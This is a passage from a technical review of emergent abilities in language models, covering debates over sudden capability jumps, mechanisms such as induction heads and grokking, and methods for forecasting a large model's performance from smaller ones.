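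On some tasks, performance falls over several increases in model size and then rises sharply. The formula p(N)^L cannot produce that fall if a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily with size, because its exact-match score must then rise too. Some other change must be involved, although it need not be abrupt.

The most important objection for the foresight premise is that finding a smooth score afterwards doesn't show that researchers could have predicted the result. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they cared about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence of this. He noted that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with roughly a thousandth of its compute, but couldn't predict other behaviours even from models with half its compute.

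Multiple-choice scores turned out to be especially hard to predict. In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that the result depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, so a forecaster would have to predict both. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and a tempting wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest spread over other possible words. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent, and so get the question wrong even though its probability for the correct option has doubled.

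Berti and colleagues also criticise the evidence that improvement is smooth. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and object that the graphs of the larger tests use a logarithmic vertical scale, on which a rise from 10 to 100 per cent can look like one ordinary step. They add that a numerical test for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis was too strict. It divided the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models and required a ratio above 100, whereas models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have a ratio of only 8.5. This last criticism does not apply to the 92 per cent figure, which came from the hand-made list. Sparse data is a bigger problem, and it affects both sides of the debate. The two largest GPT-3 models in the arithmetic tests differ in size by a factor of 26, so their scores cannot show whether improvement between those sizes was gradual.

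### Flat until the loss is low enough

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss rather than their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each one repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, models of different sizes with the same loss had almost the same scores, so their results lay on a single curve.

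On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent, taken as a geometric mean. The four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese examinations, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems.

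Du and colleagues checked the two sets of examinations with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat and then rose at the same loss. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without getting any better at identifying the correct answer. On questions with four options, a model that picks at random with complete confidence scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5 (lower is better). If it instead spreads its confidence evenly, it scores 0.75. Du and colleagues found that no model did better than 0.75 before the threshold.

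The same effect could explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they applied the Brier score to LaMDA. To rule it out, a researcher would have to check whether the smaller versions of LaMDA beat a uniform guess.

In the curves of Du and colleagues, performance stays flat, then rises gradually as loss continues to fall. This supports Wei on prediction, since anyone extending the flat part would have forecast no improvement, but it gives little support to the idea that the models mastered these subjects suddenly. The link between performance and loss also explains why an ability doesn't require a fixed model size. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text with less compute.

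The 2.2 figure applies to one set of training data and one way of dividing text into tokens, so it cannot serve as a warning level for other models. Loss also does not always determine what a model can do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. Berti and colleagues report that two models with equal loss differed greatly on a task when the test material departed from the training data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), an earlier analysis of published results, found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend with loss only 39 per cent of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

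### Abilities that depend on examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that many separate "emergent abilities" were really one, in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Most of the early tests used few-shot prompting, which supplies such examples, so a model could succeed this way. According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without examples, and the models did only slightly better than chance on all but two. One exception tested factual knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other tasks required in-context learning, and that training models to follow instructions had improved their scores without giving them real reasoning ability.

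If they were right, larger models had gained one general skill, in-context learning, that raised many scores at about the same time, and a long list of abilities overstated the number of surprises. In-context learning would still have been no easier to foresee, because nobody had designed it. The experiment is weak evidence about current models. Berti and colleagues observe that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have overtaken those that Lu and colleagues tested, and people now routinely give models a bare instruction and get a correct solution to a hard problem.

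### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analysed more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard. Across 12 benchmarks, they found that scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes dipping or levelling off, with no sharp transitions. This is good evidence that scores on broad benchmarks do not usually jump, but weaker evidence about single abilities, because averaging over many questions and many developers' models can smooth out abrupt gains.

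In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the average loss into the losses on groups of similar examples. The average curve was smooth for most of training, but there were frequent abrupt improvements on particular groups, both in synthetic arithmetic and in English text.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether sharp changes survive a continuous score. They trained hundreds of small networks on addition, varying only the random starting points at each size, and then tested them on longer sums than any they had seen. At some sizes the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on each network's worst token. However, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually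 with size. Anyone who trained one network at each size might therefore see a jump or a steady climb, depending on luck.

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that the number of facts a network learned from them changed sharply with model size. The changes also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. This result is harder than most to explain as a mirage, because the sharp changes came with model size, did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring, and involved facts the experimenters had planted.

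*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) follows small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, through training. Each test answer was a single token, so exact match could not penalise models for long answers. In one task, a model had to repeat a sequence it had just read. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. These jumps came at unpredictable moments in a single model's training. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average and more reliably, so the chance of success again changed more gradually with size than the ability did within any one model.

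How researchers decide that a model "has" an ability affects what they find. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, a 2026 study of the order in which models acquire tasks, compared 36 pairs of models. When acquiring a task meant reaching a score of 0.5, the two models in a pair tended to acquire tasks in very similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.86. When it meant reaching half of the model's own best score, the correlation fell to 0.53.

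By November 2026, neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures. It does not settle which of them reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Wei's demand for a forecast made from small models has also been partly met. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of help with the GSM8K mathematics problems. Without help, these models scored near zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. When the prompt included the worked solution with half of its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a thousandth as much, scored above 7 per cent. Scores rose smoothly with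 both more help and more compute, so there were already differences among the small models that the ordinary test could not detect.

Researchers used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer, to predict the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³ operations. They made the prediction using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. It was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, whereas a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. But the large model already existed when they made the prediction. The method also requires a benchmark with known solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, so it cannot be used for an ability that nobody has thought to test or a problem that no person or machine has solved.

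## Why an ability might appear abruptly inside a network

Scoring cannot explain jumps that also appear in continuous measures such as loss. To find other causes, researchers have examined the internal workings of small networks during training. Most of these experiments track a single network over time, whereas the jumps that started the debate appeared between finished models of different sizes. If every network gained an ability suddenly but early in training, a comparison of finished models would show no jump.

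### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks that use components called attention heads to bring in information from earlier in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then passes on a weighted mix of their contents. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

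This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head itself, can then find the token that followed A and copy it. The rule works even on random tokens, where a memorised list of common word pairs would be useless.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, the drop stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then levelled off. A drop of 0.4 means that the extra context multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 (as a geometric mean), compared with less than 1.2 before. Induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text, formed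 in the same period. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting "Dursleys" when the name recurred. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", as one would expect from copying, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The two changes could have coincided for some other reason, so the researchers altered the models to test the connection. One-layer models cannot link two heads, and they never gained much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use both a token and the one before it, one-layer models gained in-context learning too, and deeper models gained it earlier. Disabling induction heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning, and almost all of it in models built only from attention layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a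 similar test on a small transformer whose loss had suddenly fallen to near zero. Cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output lowered its accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, although those heads had helped earlier in training.

The evidence from large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not disable heads in their largest models, and had only about 15 saved copies from each training run. They acknowledge that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. The drop in loss settled at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, so this jump is abrupt during training but does not depend on model size. Induction heads alone therefore cannot explain why only the largest models passed many of the few-shot tests of 2022.

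Researchers can score each head during training for how strongly it behaves like an induction head, but the score rises together with the ability, so it gives little warning. Theory allows better prediction in a very simple case. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task in a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that three of these account for the formation of the head. In this setting, the time until the head forms grows with the square of the text's length. Nobody has a comparable formula for ordinary language models, and in the small Pythia models, the ability to repeat a sequence appeared at unpredictable times.

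### Grokking

A jump can also come long after training seems to have finished. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all the training equations correctly, which it could do by memorising them. On the test equations, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They call this late shift to a general solution "grokking". Each answer was a single symbol, so exact-match scoring of long answers cannot have caused the jump.

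Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long wait. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Then they decoded the algorithm in a finished network. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency w, it scores every candidate answer c by

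cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. At a single frequency some wrong candidates score nearly as high, so the network adds up five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the angle mechanism grew steadily while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance jumped only in the next stage, when weight decay, a training rule that pulls every parameter towards zero, removed the memorised answers. The general solution remained because it worked with smaller parameters.

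Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by calculating what the network's loss would be if it used only the five frequencies. That figure began to fall well before the loss on new pairs did. But it could not have served as a warning, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies mattered. They say they cannot predict when such a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network and apply them backwards.

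The same review describes a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising solution and a general one, which the general one wins because it is more efficient under weight decay. They used this theory to predict "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution and goes back to memorised answers, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

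Most of the evidence for grokking so far comes from small networks, and whether it occurs depends heavily on how they are trained. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Power and colleagues found that the delay shrank when they supplied more training data. Near the minimum amount of data, removing one percentage point of the equations raised the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. Large language models usually see each text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything before they find general rules. Berti and colleagues do list a method for monitoring grokking in real pre-training, based on the consistency of a model's internal routing. But grokking is better evidence that hidden progress can precede a jump than that such progress explains the jumps in large language models.

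### Many small skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling on the idea that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth average. They suppose that prediction breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They number the skills from the most to the least useful, and assume that skill k helps with a fraction of the text

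p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0

A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up p_k over all the missing skills gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_n is the loss after n skills and L_∞ is the loss that would remain after all of them. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network. Loss then falls as a power of size, as it does in experiments.

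Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to decide whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They set α to 0.4, so the 10th subtask came up about 25 times as often as the 100th. As the amount of data or number of parameters increased, the networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, yet the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

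Language models fit the theory less well. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. This would be consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and say that treating everything a model learns as discrete was probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

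*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, corrects part of this mismatch but does not fully describe scaling either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original theory to derive a formula in which the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text together limit how many skills a model can learn. Repeating text does not supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much distinct text it is trained on.

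Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text. For example, if a skill helped with one token in a billion and a model needed 1,000 examples to learn it, the model would need about a trillion tokens. Forecasters would then have advance warning without examining the network. But they would have to know which skill to count, and the theory treats skills as independent, although many probably build on others.

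### Tasks that need several skills at once

If a task needs five skills, and a model has each independently with probability q, the model succeeds with probability q⁵. The table shows how this probability rises with scale if the smallest model has each skill with probability 20 per cent and the chance of lacking a skill halves whenever parameters and data both grow tenfold.

| Parameters and data, relative to the smallest model | One skill | Two skills | Five skills |
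|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 90% | 77% |

The single skill makes its largest gain in the first step, when the five-skill task has barely begun to improve. The same arithmetic made exact-match scores jump on long answers, but partial credit may not help here, because the answer could be a single word. Testing each skill separately would reveal the progress. Without the independence assumption, if each skill has a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of having all five could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how much the gaps overlap.

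*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that understanding any passage takes a random set of skills. It also takes from published scaling laws that a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss. From these premises it proves that if a model handles single skills reasonably well, a model with ten times the parameters and data will handle pairs of skills about equally well. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four. This is plausible because, by the arithmetic above, one skill at 90 per cent, two at 95 per cent each and four at 97.5 per cent each all give a success rate of about 90 per cent.

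Tens of thousands of skills form too many sets of four for all of them to appear in the training text, so a model that handles even a tenth of these sets must be combining skills in ways it never encountered. But Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't predict a sudden jump, and they call the process "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives an abrupt change from different assumptions. It treats skills as points in a graph, and a model can combine a set of skills only if a path links every pair of them. As links are added to a random graph, clusters stay small until the average point has about one link, and then a giant cluster forms quickly. Both results are mathematical, and whether the change is sudden depends on how each theory defines having an ability.

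Experiments offer some support for this explanation. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes image generators trained on a synthetic task. Their ability to produce new combinations of concepts depended on the product of their progress on each concept, and it appeared suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* may show the same effect. It describes a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned Shakespeare one character at a time. The model's shift to whole words was visible in its vocabulary but not in its loss. A five-letter word needs five correct characters, so steady improvement on characters could explain at least part of the shift.

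*What do Language Models Learn and When?* examines larger models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Its composite tasks chain simple ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the composite no earlier than its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in 3 before both. All three involved picking out a word's first letter, so the test of that skill may be at fault.

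The researchers also predicted how a model's score on a composite task would change over training, using its scores on tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions accounted for about 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. They don't provide advance warning, because each prediction used the other tasks' scores from the same moment in training, and the researchers took the representations only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. Testing the component skills is a more practical way to get warning, if someone has identified them.

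### Luck at the start of training

A number called the seed determines the random parameters from which a network starts training. Zhao and colleagues, whose addition networks split into successes and failures, used 200 seeds at each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more gradually. Successful networks first appeared abruptly, once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most networks of that size still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret that size as the minimum capacity the task requires.

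Most published scaling curves have only one training run at each network size. Suppose that at four successive sizes the chance of learning an ability is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. A laboratory that trained one network at each size would see a single clean jump from failure to success about 71 per cent of the time. It would come after the first size in 15 per cent of cases, after the second in 34 per cent and after the third in 23 per cent, even though none of these sizes is a real threshold.

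An average score can also hide differences between networks. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small transformers per setting to turn statements into questions. When they raised the share of sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule to 10 per cent, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent, but some networks still scored zero because they had learned a simpler rule based on word order. Three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, while most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and a few scored zero, so the deeper networks applied a rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

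The largest networks in the study were versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these repeatedly from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues randomised the last layers 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller model split into runs that scored near zero and runs that scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All runs of the larger model did at least about as well as guessing. A score near zero means the model failed to answer in the required format, so the split has more to do with format than knowledge. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions.

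Training a small network many times could give some warning, because a few runs may learn an ability by luck at a size where most fail. If one run in 20 succeeds, a single run has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the ability, but 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. Researchers would need a test for the ability, but they would not need to understand the networks' internals.

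## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

Training a small network many times may show that an ability is achievable, but a developer about to pay for one very large network wants to know how well that network will perform. The usual approach is to train several small models, measure something that changes steadily with scale, and extend the trend. This works well for predicting loss but has a mixed record for particular abilities, and it works worst for abilities that the small models lack.

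### The formula for loss

Language-model forecasting took off with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given plenty of data, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for data and compute, while the network's shape (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference. The formula can't hold for ever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten before then.

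Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs. Training compute is roughly 6ND operations.

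With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made a model 5.5 times as large and trained it on 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law had fitted their own data closely, but it led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of training data they used.

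The later formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots on a published graph and refitted the constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula then gives

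L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

This is an extrapolation, because the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes about 1/4,900 of the compute, has a predicted loss of 2.53. Reducing the loss from 2.53 to 1.97 raises the typical probability given to the correct token from about 8 to 14 per cent.

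The original constants, in the unrounded form that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files, give almost the same answer for the small model and drift away from it as models grow:

| Model | Loss with refitted constants | Loss with original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 1.92 |
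| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.82 | 1.69 |

Most of the disagreement at large sizes comes from E, the floor, which small models reveal only indirectly. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to different samples of networks with 4 to 34 million parameters, the fits agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because each gave a different estimate of E. The same experiments explain why many researchers had found small models useless for forecasting. Small networks are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. The researchers saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they obtained one that extrapolated accurately to a network about eight times larger than any in the fit.

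### From a loss to a score

Because loss is an average, we can't infer from a predicted loss of 1.97 whether a model will be able to write a working program. Some tasks also don't follow the general trend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which models had become worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecaster extending the earlier results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

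The usual way to get from compute to a score has two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss, and an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models converts the loss into a score:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half the gain, and k sets the steepness. Small errors in the loss can become large ones in the score. With invented but plausible values of b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 1.95, the two predictions for Chinchilla in the table, 1.97 and 1.92, become scores of 59 and 68 per cent.

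Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave task performance uncertain, as the 39 per cent figure in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* suggests. Scores on multiple-choice tests are even harder to predict, because a curve based on average loss doesn't show how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed affects the score.

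In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the forecast with a small neural network instead of an S-shaped curve. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each with a record of how the model's accuracy changed on 66 tasks. The network takes as input the accuracies from the first 20 per cent of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual tokens. It then predicts the accuracies for the rest of the run.

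The predictor's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers had given the curves the true future loss. It also did better on tasks and model families that were absent from its training data. It predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score with 76.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.7 per cent for the curves. About nine-tenths of the reduction in error came from using the history of accuracies, and the rest from the token probabilities.

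Many of these scores hardly moved, so an error of two points is not as small as it sounds. On MMLU, always predicting the average accuracy in the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, the S-shaped curve gave 3.6 and the network gave 2.0, so the curve was barely better than the average. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the errors were 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points. The forecasts also covered only the remainder of the same training run, at most five times the compute already used, and only tasks with a fixed set of answers. A developer could use such a tool to abandon a disappointing run early, but it would be less help in deciding whether to build a model a hundred times larger.

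Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well a model predicts solutions to the task itself instead of general text. They gave the model an expert's written solution and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example by how often the expert's next token was among its top five guesses. Because the model does not have to solve the problem, this method can show progress on problems that the model would fail by itself.

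They tried this on 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. A combination of these measures, chosen using four of the benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate test that followed models through training, the method predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. The expert solutions in the ranking test came from three strong open models, so the method doesn't depend on human experts, but it does require a person or model that can already write a reasonable solution.

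### Counting rare successes

In the best-known advance forecast of an ability, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before the model had finished training. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Small models fail most of these problems on any one attempt, so their score can look like zero, but thousands of attempts can reveal a measurable pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed).

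OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems fell as a power of training compute C:

average of −ln(pass rate) ≈ c · C^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. This steady law can look like a sudden jump on an ordinary graph. If the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 per cent goes to about 3, 18 and 42 per cent over the next three increases.

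OpenAI published results for only one of the six groups of problems, the third easiest, and the forecast for that group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. However, it left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it was forecasting the growth of an ability that the small models already had to a slight degree.

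Predictions from public models have worked over a shorter range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller and less-trained Pythia models to predict the pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter version on one benchmark. The predictions were useful if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all the models were below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI may have been able to predict over a wider range because it had designed its training methods to behave consistently across model sizes, which outsiders working with finished models cannot do.

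### Putting many models on one scale

A single family of models usually has too few sizes to trace a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this problem by combining 77 public models from 21 families. The families differ in their data and methods, so equal compute does not produce equal ability, but the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks still rose and fell together. One number, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97 per cent.

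Ruan and colleagues treat these three numbers, S, as a model's position in a shared space of capabilities. For a model from family f trained with compute C,

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

where θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. The score on a more complicated task is then

score ≈ σ(β · S + c), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where β and c belong to the task and are the same for every family. A forecaster can therefore learn the task's curve from one company's models and apply it to another's.

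They tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the two tasks without arithmetic, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They used a lower cutoff for arithmetic because many of the 47 models had already mastered it. Their curves predicted where scores would begin to rise sharply, often from models that scored only slightly above chance, and were much more accurate than curves based on compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions on the four tasks were still accurate.

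This is strong evidence that some jumps look abrupt only because researchers had tested too few models. Ruan and colleagues also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. But that prediction relied on GPT-4's scores on the standard benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. To forecast a future model, they would first have to predict its position S from compute, which would add error.

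Benchmarks wear out, which makes long trends hard to follow. A test that challenged models in 2020 is too easy for current ones, and a test that challenges current models would have given every 2020 model a zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by estimating a capability c for each model and a difficulty d and slope s for each benchmark, so that

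score ≈ σ(s(c − d))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks.

The scale fixes WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of σ(1.60), or 83 per cent. OpenAI had reported 87.5 per cent. For GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, the formula predicts 93 per cent.

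With 1,324 scores from 179 models, the formula accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores each. The capability estimates also accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in a different measure, the logarithm of the length of the tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete. A typical single benchmark accounted for 62 per cent. A single capability estimate does not show how a model is specialised. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, and Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

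All these curves assume a fixed relation between compute and ability, but post-training can change it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results from about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

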